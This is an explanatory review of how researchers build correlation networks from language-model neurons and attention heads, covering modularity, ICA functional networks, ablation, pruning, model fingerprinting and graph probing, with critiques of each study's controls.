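# Finding structure in language models from correlated neuron and attention-head activity

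## How recorded activity is turned into a network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It has thousands of components, each of which produces numbers as the model processes text. Researchers can record these numbers over many texts, link the components that respond together, and look for groups in the resulting network. They don't have to choose a task to study first, and they hope the groups show how the model divides up its work. The procedure and its vocabulary come from brain imaging. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activity of two parts, usually a correlation. Structural connectivity is the wiring that lets one part influence another.

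### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position, and each layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ is

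$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $f$ is what the MLP adds.

An attention head moves information between token positions. It reads the stream at the current token and at earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of hidden values, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. Each hidden value, after the nonlinear function, is an MLP neuron.

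GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still popular for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 1,024 attention heads in total and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, or about 459,000 neurons in all.

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), these components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. All the heads in a layer therefore read the same vectors, and their activity can rise and fall together even when the heads do unrelated things. This common-input confound is one reason correlation can mislead about function.

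Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use it for the MLP hidden unit. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, use it for a residual coordinate, which is one entry of a layer's hidden state, so Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 768 "neurons" per layer. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, had already used the word loosely, for the single dimensions of a representation, and a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, extends it to any single output dimension of any component. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*,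 use it for an entry of the MLP's output, after the second matrix. These entries lie along the same axes as residual coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate its axes, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But the rotation would change the correlations between coordinates. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that each have variance 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so they correlate at 0.6. The axes of an MLP's hidden layer can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Training does settle on one definite set of axes for the residual stream, so a network of residual coordinates is a fact about that particular model, but a model with the same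 behaviour could have quite different links.

### From components to links

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies most of the usual pipeline to attention heads, treating each head as a node in the network. This keeps the network small, since GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads. The MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, so studies at that level need some way to avoid computing the correlation for every pair.

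Next comes the activity signal, one number per node for each token or each prompt. An MLP neuron already has one, its value after the nonlinear function. A head does not, since its output is a whole vector, and Li and colleagues used the length of that vector:

$$x_i(t) = \lVert o_i(t) \rVert_2$$

where $o_i(t)$ is what head $i$ adds to the stream at token $t$. The length measures how much the head writes and discards the direction. Two heads that always write large vectors at the same tokens will correlate strongly even if their contributions cancel. Shilov and colleagues chose a different kind of signal, an attribution, which estimates from gradients how much a neuron influenced the model's prediction. A neuron can have a high value and a low attribution if nothing later in the model makes use of it.

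The network also depends on the corpus. For GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues recorded activity over 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and obtained one network for the model. Zheng and colleagues computed a separate network for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, about 10,000 networks per model, to compare texts. In a single network computed over a mixed corpus, two heads may correlate only because both are more active on computer code than on prose.

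The usual measure of dependence is the Pearson correlation. For signals $x_i$ and $x_j$ with means $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_j$,

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 (one signal rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to 1. To take out the effect of a third signal $z$, researchers use the partial correlation:

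$$r_{ij\cdot z}=\frac{r_{ij}-r_{iz}\,r_{jz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{iz}^2)(1-r_{jz}^2)}}$$

Suppose two heads correlate at 0.6 and each correlates at 0.7 with a third variable, $z$. Their partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22, so $z$ accounts for most of the apparent link. Li and colleagues used the length of the residual stream vector as $z$. They predicted each head's signal from $z$ by linear regression, subtracted the prediction and correlated the remainders, which is equivalent to using the formula. Statisticians often use "partial correlation" for a stricter measure that holds all the other nodes fixed at once. Li and colleagues controlled for only one number per token, so the links still reflect any other input the heads share.

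For signals that are either on or off, a count can replace the correlation. For each pair of neurons, Shilov and colleagues counted the prompts on which both were among the most influential. Neurons that are influential on almost every prompt will share many prompts with every other neuron, so they converted each count into a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies.

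The last decision before the search for groups is which correlations to keep as links. Zheng and colleagues tried keeping only the strongest 1% of links. Li and colleagues kept the strengths of positive correlations but set negative ones to zero, partly because subtracting a shared signal can create negative correlations, a problem known from brain imaging. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of image classifiers, squared the correlations instead. Two units that correlate at −0.9 would have no link under Li and colleagues' rule and a link of 0.81 under Hod and colleagues' rule. The same recording can therefore give different groups even with the same grouping algorithm.

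### Communities and modularity

A community is a group of nodes with stronger links to one another than to the rest of the network. The most common score for a division into communities is modularity. A node's total strength is the sum of its links. Let $T$ be the total strength of all nodes together, $K_c$ that of the nodes in community $c$, and $L_c$ the strength of the links inside $c$, with each link counted twice, once from either end. Then

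$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{T}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{T}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the share of all link strength that falls inside the community. The squared term is the share expected there if the nodes kept their total strengths but connected at random. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is 1 in the basic version.

For example, suppose a network has four heads, A, B, C and D. The links A–B and C–D have strength 0.8, and the four cross links (A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D) have strength 0.1. Each head has total strength 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, so $T$ = 4. If the network is divided into {A,B} and {C,D}, each community has one inside link of 0.8, counted from both ends, so $L_c$ = 1.6. Its two heads give $K_c$ = 2. Each community contributes 1.6/4 − (2/4)² = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so $Q$ = 0.3. This is the difference between the 80% of link strength that falls inside the communities and the 50% expected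 by chance.

Other divisions score lower. Putting all four heads in one community scores 0, putting each head in its own community scores −0.25, and the wrong pairing, {A,C} and {B,D}, scores −0.4.

Researchers can try every division of four nodes but not of 144, so for larger networks they use shortcuts such as the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own community. It moves single nodes to whichever neighbouring community raises the score most, until no move raises it further, then collapses each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller network. In the example, A joins B and C joins D. Merging the two pairs would lower $Q$ from 0.3 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

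Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that the Louvain algorithm can produce communities that are badly connected or even disconnected. A node that holds a community together may move to another one, leaving behind pieces with no link between them. Once the algorithm has collapsed those pieces into one node, it cannot separate them. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before each collapse that can split a community into better-connected parts, and they proved that it always returns connected communities. Disconnected communities are unlikely in a dense correlation network, where nearly every pair has some link, but are more of a concern in sparse networks. Shilov and colleagues, whose network keeps only pairs above a threshold, used Leiden.

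A higher resolution parameter $\gamma$ gives more and smaller communities. In the four-head example, the two pairs are the best division for any $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 3.2. Below 0.4, the best division is a single community of four, and above 3.2, each head is its own community. The data don't determine the right $\gamma$. Li and colleagues tried 16 values from 0.5 to 2.0 and kept the division with the largest $Q$. Unless their software rescored all the divisions at one common $\gamma$, this rule selects the lowest value, 0.5, which gives the fewest and largest communities. A larger $\gamma$ subtracts more from the score of any given division, so the best attainable $Q$ can only fall as $\gamma$ rises.

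Modularity also has a resolution limit, which means it can hide small communities by merging them into larger ones. Traag and colleagues describe an alternative score, the Constant Potts Model, that avoids this. It compares the links inside a community with $\gamma$ times the number of pairs in it, so $\gamma$ acts as a minimum density. Shilov and colleagues used this score at six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. Their links are z-scores, so $\gamma = 32$ requires an average z-score of roughly 32 over all pairs in a community.

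### Scores for comparing groupings

Sometimes researchers already have labels for some of the nodes, such as the roles that earlier experiments assigned to particular heads. Three common scores measure how well the communities match these labels.

Purity, as Li and colleagues define it, is the share of labelled nodes that lie in the community where most of their class lies. (Many textbooks define it the other way round, by the majority class of each community, and that version has the opposite bias.)

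Normalised mutual information is

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}$$

where $H(C)$ and $H(Y)$ are the entropies of the communities and of the labels, that is, how many bits it takes on average to state a node's community or its label, and $I(C;Y)$ is how many of those bits one saves by knowing the other.

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same nodes by counting pairs. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group, $E$ the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and $M$ the average, over the two groupings, of the number of pairs each places in the same group. The index is $(S-E)/(M-E)$. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

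Eight heads with four roles, two heads per role, are enough to show how the scores differ:

| Communities found | Purity | NMI | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One community of eight | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two communities of four, each with two whole roles | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Four communities that match the roles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight communities of one | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

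Purity is perfect in the first row, although the grouping contains no information. A class loses purity only when a boundary between communities splits it, and a grouping with few, large communities has few boundaries. NMI can also be misleadingly high. It is 0.80 in the last row, although that grouping puts no two heads together. The adjusted Rand index avoids both problems here. For real data, the scores should be compared with their chance levels. When Li and colleagues shuffled the role labels of heads in GPT-2 Small, purity still averaged about 0.66 and NMI about 0.17, so 0.66 is the baseline for any purity they report for that model.

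### Null models and ablation

A search that maximises modularity will usually find a positive score even in a random network, because it picks the best of a vast number of divisions. A null model supplies the comparison. It is randomised data, or a randomised network, that keeps some properties of the original and destroys the one in question. Li and colleagues used several:

- They scrambled each head's signal in time while preserving its own rhythm, which destroys the coordination between heads.
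- They rewired the network at random while each node kept its number of links.
- They permuted the heads within each layer, to test structural connectivity.
- They shuffled the labels and left the communities alone.

The pipeline was also run on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights, to see how much structure comes from the architecture alone. Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others. For example, communities that are stronger than those found in time-scrambled signals may still reflect only which layer each head is in.

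Such a test gives a p-value, the share of randomised versions that score at least as high as the real one. Li and colleagues made 10,000 randomised versions per test and counted the real one among them, so their p-values cannot go below about 0.0001. A p-value at that floor means no randomised version scored as high as the real one, but it does not measure how strong the structure is.

The final step is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measure the change in the model's behaviour. Communities make it practical to ablate groups of components by narrowing down which groups to test. GPT-2 Small has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, and Sajjad and colleagues note that testing every combination to find the important groups is computationally intractable. Their survey mentions work from 2020 that, for this reason, clustered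 neurons by correlation before ablating them. Removing many components at once often does damage whichever ones they are, so an ablated group also needs a control. Hod and colleagues compared each of their groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

### Work before 2024

Li and colleagues trace functional connectivity to a 1995 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study of the motor cortex in resting people. The scanner measures the oxygen level of the blood, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue that each contain thousands of nerve cells. In a language model, researchers can read every internal value exactly.

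The first studies to look for such groups of units mostly used image classifiers. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) linked neurons by the size of the weights between them, not by recorded activity. Their null model was the same network with its weights shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, divided into clusters more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the divisions were far from clean in absolute terms. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of that work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic". In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters and found 60% of the squared weight inside them, compared with 50% for a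 random split.

Hod and colleagues tried both weights and correlated activity as links between neurons, and the two worked about equally well. Unusually many of their groups caused more damage when removed than random groups did, but the typical group was not always more damaging. Groups from correlated activity were more important than random ones on average in VGG-16, a large image classifier, but not in ResNet18, another classifier.

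A more serious problem for the whole approach is that units with correlated activity may not have similar effects on the output. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) measured the similarity of hidden units in small networks both by how the units respond to inputs and by how changes in the units affect the output. Different measures of response agreed well with one another about the clusters, and so did different measures of effect, but there was little agreement between the two kinds of measure. Correlation of activity measures response and ablation measures effect, so in these networks a group found by correlation need not have been a group by ablation.

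An early study, from 2022, looked for modules in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, using ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. It compared the vectors that the layers produced and found that texts of the same kind often gave similar vectors in the late layers, but it found no strong evidence for or against modules. Comparing vectors in this way also does not show which components produced them.

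Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, copied a brain-imaging experiment more literally. They gave Meta's Galactica-125M, a small model for scientific text, alternating blocks of prompts, ten on a topic such as pathology and eleven on other subjects. They then tested whether each of 259,744 internal values differed between the two kinds of block. The sets of responsive values overlapped most for pathology and medical imaging, and recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with new prompts. In a held-out run, the best-matching set identified the topic in all five cases. The researchers grouped values that followed the same topic, without measuring links between pairs of values, and did not test how removing values would affect the model.

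These studies are now of historical interest because their models are small and old, and the image classifiers among them have no attention heads and do not predict text. Later work still uses several of their methods and has yet to resolve how a unit's responses relate to what it does in the model.

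## Neuron groups found by independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds groups without first building a network of pairwise links. In brain imaging, researchers use it to split a scan into functional networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together. In February 2025, Liu and colleagues applied it to the language models GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Zhipu's ChatGLM3-6B-base. They recorded the MLP outputs of all layers together, which gives 9,216 units in GPT-2 (12 layers of 768), 73,728 in Qwen and 114,688 in ChatGLM3. Each unit is the amount an MLP adds to one coordinate of the residual stream.

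### How ICA separates signals

ICA treats each unit's signal as a sum of hidden source signals:

$$x_i(t)=\sum_{k} a_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of unit $i$ at token $t$, $s_k(t)$ is the value of source $k$, and $a_{ik}$ is how strongly source $k$ appears in unit $i$. The weights $a_{ik}$ form the mixing matrix. Researchers know only the $x_i$, so to recover the sources and weights they assume that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one source at a token carries no information about the others.

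Liu and colleagues used the FastICA algorithm, which starts by whitening the signals. It subtracts each signal's mean, then combines the signals into new ones that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This step uses all the information in the correlations, but it doesn't identify the sources, because any rotation of the whitened signals also gives uncorrelated signals with variance 1.

FastICA chooses the rotation that makes the signals' distributions as far from Gaussian as possible. *Blind foreground subtraction for intensity mapping experiments* (2014), a cosmology paper that uses the same algorithm, explains that, by the central limit theorem, a mixture of independent signals should be closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. Suppose a source is +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the other half. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's tails that is 0 for a Gaussian,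 is −2. An equal mixture of two such sources, rescaled to variance 1, has an excess kurtosis of −1. Rotating the signals to move their excess kurtosis as far from 0 as possible recovers the sources. If the sources were Gaussian, every rotation would give the same distributions, which is why *Homotopic Group ICA for Multi-Subject Brain Imaging Data* (2013) lists non-Gaussian sources as a requirement of the method.

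In practice, FastICA starts with a random weight vector $w$ of length 1 and updates it repeatedly using the whitened data $z$:

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\left[z\,g(w^{\top}z)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[g'(w^{\top}z)\right]w$$

The function $g$ is usually a hyperbolic tangent. After each update, the algorithm rescales $w$ to length 1. To find several sources, it also keeps their weight vectors at right angles so that they don't all converge to the same source.

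Finally, the researchers undo the whitening to get the mixing matrix and apply a threshold to it. The units with large weights for a source make up one functional network. Liu and colleagues found ten networks in GPT-2 for AG News, a collection of news items, each with 15 to 72 units.

The Louvain algorithm puts every node in exactly one community, but ICA gives each unit a weight for every source, so a unit can belong to several networks or to none. The sizes of the ten AG News networks add up to 366, while in another experiment on the same texts, ten networks covered only 86 different units. If both figures come from the same decomposition, the average unit in a network belongs to about four of them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoided overlap in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, a forerunner from the same laboratory. They learned 64 activity patterns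 from the same kind of unit in BERT and three Llama models, then assigned each unit only to the pattern in which it had the largest weight.

ICA has no resolution parameter, but researchers must decide how many sources to look for, and the data don't settle that number either.

### Do the same networks recur?

If the networks are real parts of a model, they should reappear in new text. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 100 samples from each of four text types (news, encyclopaedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code) and ran ICA on the combined recordings to get ten template networks. They then ran ICA separately on each of 100 new samples per type and compared the results with the templates.

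Their measure of similarity was intersection over union (IoU), the number of units that two networks share divided by the number that belong to either. They counted anything above 0.2 as a match, because networks that similar look alike to the eye. Two networks of 30 units each reach 0.2 when they share ten. Adding up the matches over all ten templates gives:

| Model | News | Encyclopaedia | Mathematics | Code |
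|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

GPT-2 has many matches, but it is hard to tell from the counts what share of samples contained a match. One template has 208 matches in 100 encyclopaedia samples, so some samples must have contained several networks that matched it. In Qwen, two templates account for 441 of the 648 matches, and four of the ten templates have three or fewer each. ChatGLM3 has almost no matches.

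Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components per sample are too few to isolate the parts. They don't conclude that larger models have fewer networks. They suggest that longer texts and more components would bring more matches, but they tested neither idea. They split recordings into as many as 512 networks for a different experiment but did not repeat the matching with them. The three models also come from different developers and had different training, so size may not be the reason for the decline.

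The matches in GPT-2 need a null model too. Two random sets of 30 units out of 9,216 would share about 0.1 units on average, so random overlap can't explain the matches. But if a few units have very large values on almost any text, they will pass the threshold in many networks, and those networks will match whether or not the model reuses any function. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their counts with counts from scrambled recordings.

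### Removing the networks

For the ablation experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on several standard tasks. They then zeroed the units in ten networks, under 2% of all units, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing a random 15%. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% removed | Ten networks removed |
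|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| AG News (which of four topics?) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| SQuAD (answer a question from a passage) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

On SST-2, which has two possible answers, the damaged model is barely better than guessing. But some networks matter more than others. When Liu and colleagues removed the ten networks one at a time on AG News, four of the removals caused nearly all the damage. Removing one network of 15 units cut accuracy to 0.675, while removing another of the same size left it at 0.848.

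The random control looks generous, since it removes many more units. But it doesn't control for how large the units' values are, and the method favours units with large values. If the sources are independent and have variance 1, a unit's weight for a source is

$$a_{ik}=r_{ik}\,\sigma_i$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the correlation between the unit and the source and $\sigma_i$ is the unit's standard deviation. A unit with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1 gets a weight of 5. A unit with a standard deviation of 1 can never get more than 1, however closely it follows the source. Transformers do have a few residual coordinates with extreme values, so a threshold on $a_{ik}$ may mostly pick out these.

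Random removal can also miss a few units that the whole model depends on. Qin, Yu and colleagues (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, 2025) searched 21 models for such units. Zeroing five of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11 to about 1.5 million. Most of the units they found are outputs of the MLP's second matrix, the same kind that Liu and colleagues removed. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was still 0.46 after they removed two units, but fell to 0.000005 after they removed a third. A random 15% of units would include all three about once in 300 draws. Qin and colleagues write that they ruled out extreme scale as the reason these units matter, but their search ranks units by how far their values move when noise is added to the input, which also favours large values.

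A fairer control for Liu and colleagues' experiment would remove the same number of units from the same layers, matched for standard deviation. Without it, their result shows that ICA finds units the model needs, but not that the grouping matters. Zeroing a unit can also push activity outside its normal range and so exaggerate the unit's importance, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

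The two larger models were not fine-tuned and answered prompts in words. With the ten networks removed, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0.000 on SST-2 and from 0.395 to 0.000 on QNLI. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the relevant skill could still guess and be right about half the time. A score of zero means that Qwen had stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3 also stopped giving usable answers in some cases when Liu and colleagues asked it to summarise a news article with one network removed at a time. Depending on the network, it produced endlessly repeated numbers, text that switched between English and Chinese, or a two-word reply. It still wrote a readable summary with the largest network (4,016 units) removed.

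Some scores were low before any removal. The intact ChatGLM3 scored 0.107 on QNLI, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Such scores can't show that a network supports a particular skill.

### Keeping only the networks

Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the units in the networks and setting all others to zero. On SST-2, GPT-2 scored 0.520 with 58 units, 0.839 with 560, and 0.916 with 1,357 (15% of its units), the same score as the intact model. They conclude that about 10% of units are enough for acceptable performance, but the share varies by task. On QNLI, GPT-2 needed 2,111 units (23%) to reach 0.856.

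This test has no random control. The researchers could have kept 1,357 random units, or the 1,357 with the largest standard deviations, and measured how much worse the model became. The test is also less drastic than it sounds, because it removes only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, and the attention heads still write to every coordinate.

The apparent success on CoLA, where the model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, is probably not real. Qwen scored 0.6913 when intact and the same with 6,694, 8,330, 10,602 or 6,349 units kept. ChatGLM3 also had this score in its four largest tests. A model gets 0.6913 on the standard CoLA validation set by calling every sentence acceptable.

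In their January 2026 revision of the abstract, Liu and colleagues dropped the claim that a subset of networks is enough to keep a model working. They still describe the networks as indispensable, and add that amplifying their activity can improve performance overall or on specific tasks.

### Pruning with functional networks

If the networks hold the units a model needs, they should help with pruning, the removal of parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, with several changes to the method. They recorded the values inside the MLP, before its last matrix, so their units correspond to MLP neurons rather than residual coordinates. They standardised each unit to variance 1 so that units with large values had no advantage. To save computation, they ran ICA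 on one layer at a time, so no network could span layers.

They also switched to CanICA, a variant that looks for networks whose weights are independent across units, whereas the earlier method looked for sources that are independent across tokens. They ran it on groups of 40 texts, extracted 128 networks each time, and kept the units that appeared in any network.

The most useful comparison is with FLAP, a pruning method that scores each unit separately by how much its value fluctuates. Both methods can add a constant to make up for the removed units, and with that correction the perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

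| Model | Intact | ICA, 20% pruned | FLAP, 20% pruned | ICA, 30% pruned | FLAP, 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 11.6 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 25.5 | 23.9 |

ICA is slightly better at 20% and worse at 30%. Grouping the units therefore adds little here to studying each one on its own. The authors suggest that networks spanning all layers might do better, and that a linear method like ICA may miss some dependencies.

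### Identifying a model's origin

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the networks to check whether someone built a supposedly new model from an existing one. Its functional network fingerprint depends only on whether the two models have networks with similar activity, not on what those networks do.

The researchers ran ten Wikipedia texts through both models, recorded the residual stream after one layer, and extracted 64 networks from each model. They averaged the units in each network to get one value per token. For each of the 4,096 pairs of networks, one from each model, they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of values, and averaged it over the texts. The fingerprint score is the highest of these averages. As a baseline, they used CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures whether inputs with similar internal vectors in one model also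 have similar vectors in the other.

| Models compared | Relation | Fingerprint | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Common base, much further training | 0.833 | 0.970 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Layers added, then trained further | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.465 | 0.683 |
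| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Unrelated | 0.377 | 0.794 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B | Unrelated | 0.322 | 0.907 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Same architecture, separate training | 0.206 | 0.416 |

The fingerprint separates related from unrelated models better than CKA does, and it still gives a high score after pruning. When the researchers removed half of Vicuna's parameters with one method, CKA between the original and the pruned model fell to 0.001, while the fingerprint score was 0.675. But the gap between related and unrelated models is narrow. The lowest score for a related pair in the table is 0.465, and the highest for an unrelated pair is 0.377. Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises the scores of unrelated models too. Scores also depend on the number of networks, and with ten per model instead of 64, the related models ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 scored only 0.320.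 Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so their activity doesn't line up token by token, which may lower their scores regardless of how similar their networks are.

Agreement between two models is not evidence that their networks have linguistic functions. When the researchers replaced the texts with random tokens, the agreement score for Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B was still 0.743, compared with 0.872 on Wikipedia text in the same experiment. Inherited weights can evidently produce similar networks in two models even if those networks play no part in understanding language.

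Further training also seems to preserve the positions of the networks. When the researchers measured units in Code Llama, a further-trained version of Llama 2, at the same positions as Llama-2-7B-chat's networks, the activity correlated at 0.653 on average. In Amber, which has the same architecture but was trained from scratch, the average was −0.001. This fits the idea that each training run produces its own axes for the residual stream, so rotating those axes might evade the fingerprint. The researchers showed that the fingerprint survives reordering and rescaling, but they did not test rotation.

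## Correlation graphs within a layer and their hub neurons

In June 2025, four months after Liu and colleagues' ICA study, Zheng and colleagues introduced graph probing, which uses the pairwise correlations directly instead of looking for groups. For each text and layer, it builds a graph that links the layer's residual coordinates by their correlations over the text. A probe, a small model trained to predict something from another model's internal values, then uses the graph to estimate how well the language model predicted the text.

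### Predicting perplexity from the links

The measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave each token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Zheng and colleagues computed the perplexity of every text, discarded the highest and lowest 1%, and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. They trained the probe on 80% of the texts and tested it on the others.

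Their main probe is a graph neural network. It learns a vector $\varphi_j$ of 32 numbers for each coordinate $j$, and for each text it computes

$$u_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,\varphi_j\,\Theta\Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the correlation between coordinates $i$ and $j$, $\Theta$ is a learned matrix, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The probe takes the average and the maximum of the $u_i$ over all coordinates, and a small network predicts the perplexity from these. The learned values are the same for every text, so the predictions differ between texts only because the correlations differ.

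The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. The June 2025 version of the paper gives these results on held-out texts:

| Model | All links, linear probe | All links, nonlinear probe | Strongest 10% of links, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.797 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
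| Pythia-160M | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.776 |

Every layer of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M gave good predictions of perplexity, and the middle layers gave the best. With only the strongest 1% of links, predicted and actual perplexities still correlated at above 0.71, though 0.71 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most about 0.5. In Pythia-12B, 1% was enough for an $R^2$ of 0.897. The number of links may matter more than the percentage, since 1% of the links in a Pythia-12B layer, which has 5,120 coordinates, is about 131,000, while 10% in Pythia-160M is only about 29,000.

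### Do correlations hold more information than activations?

In their January 2026 revision, Zheng and colleagues report that probes on correlations reached an $R^2$ of about 0.85 to 0.91, compared with about 0.39 to 0.43 for probes on activations. Correlations also did better, by up to 67.7%, at predicting the location or date of things named in a text, a task earlier researchers used to show that models represent space and time. They were better for detecting hallucinations (false statements by the model) and, by an average of 9.39%, for identifying which of ten academic subjects a question came from. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network of correlations is far richer in information than the activations.

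This can't be true of the activations as a whole, because the correlations are computed from them. For a 256-token text, one layer of GPT-2 produces 256 × 768 = 196,608 values. The correlation matrix has 768² = 589,824 entries, which cover 294,528 distinct pairs. There are more pairs than values, but their correlations add no new information.

The claim therefore depends on what the activation probe received, and Zheng and colleagues say little about that. They label the perplexity baseline as average activation, which would be one number per coordinate, or 768 for GPT-2. For hallucinations they used the values at the last token. The correlation probe had 384 times as many inputs as a probe on average activation would, and even 1% of the links is nearly four times as many. The comparison is thus between a detailed summary of the text and a crude one, though the correlation probe's advantage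 isn't just overfitting, because its scores come from held-out texts.

Averaging over tokens also discards the correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates take the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on alternate tokens of one text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on alternate tokens of another. Both coordinates average 0 in both texts, but their correlation is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. A probe given each token's activations could tell the texts apart as easily as one given the correlations.

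Zheng and colleagues report no baseline with access to the same information. One such baseline would be a probe that reads the activations token by token before pooling them. Another would be to rotate the residual stream's axes at random and recompute the correlations. If the rotated correlations predicted perplexity equally well, the useful information would be in how the whole vector varies over the text, not specifically in the links between particular coordinates.

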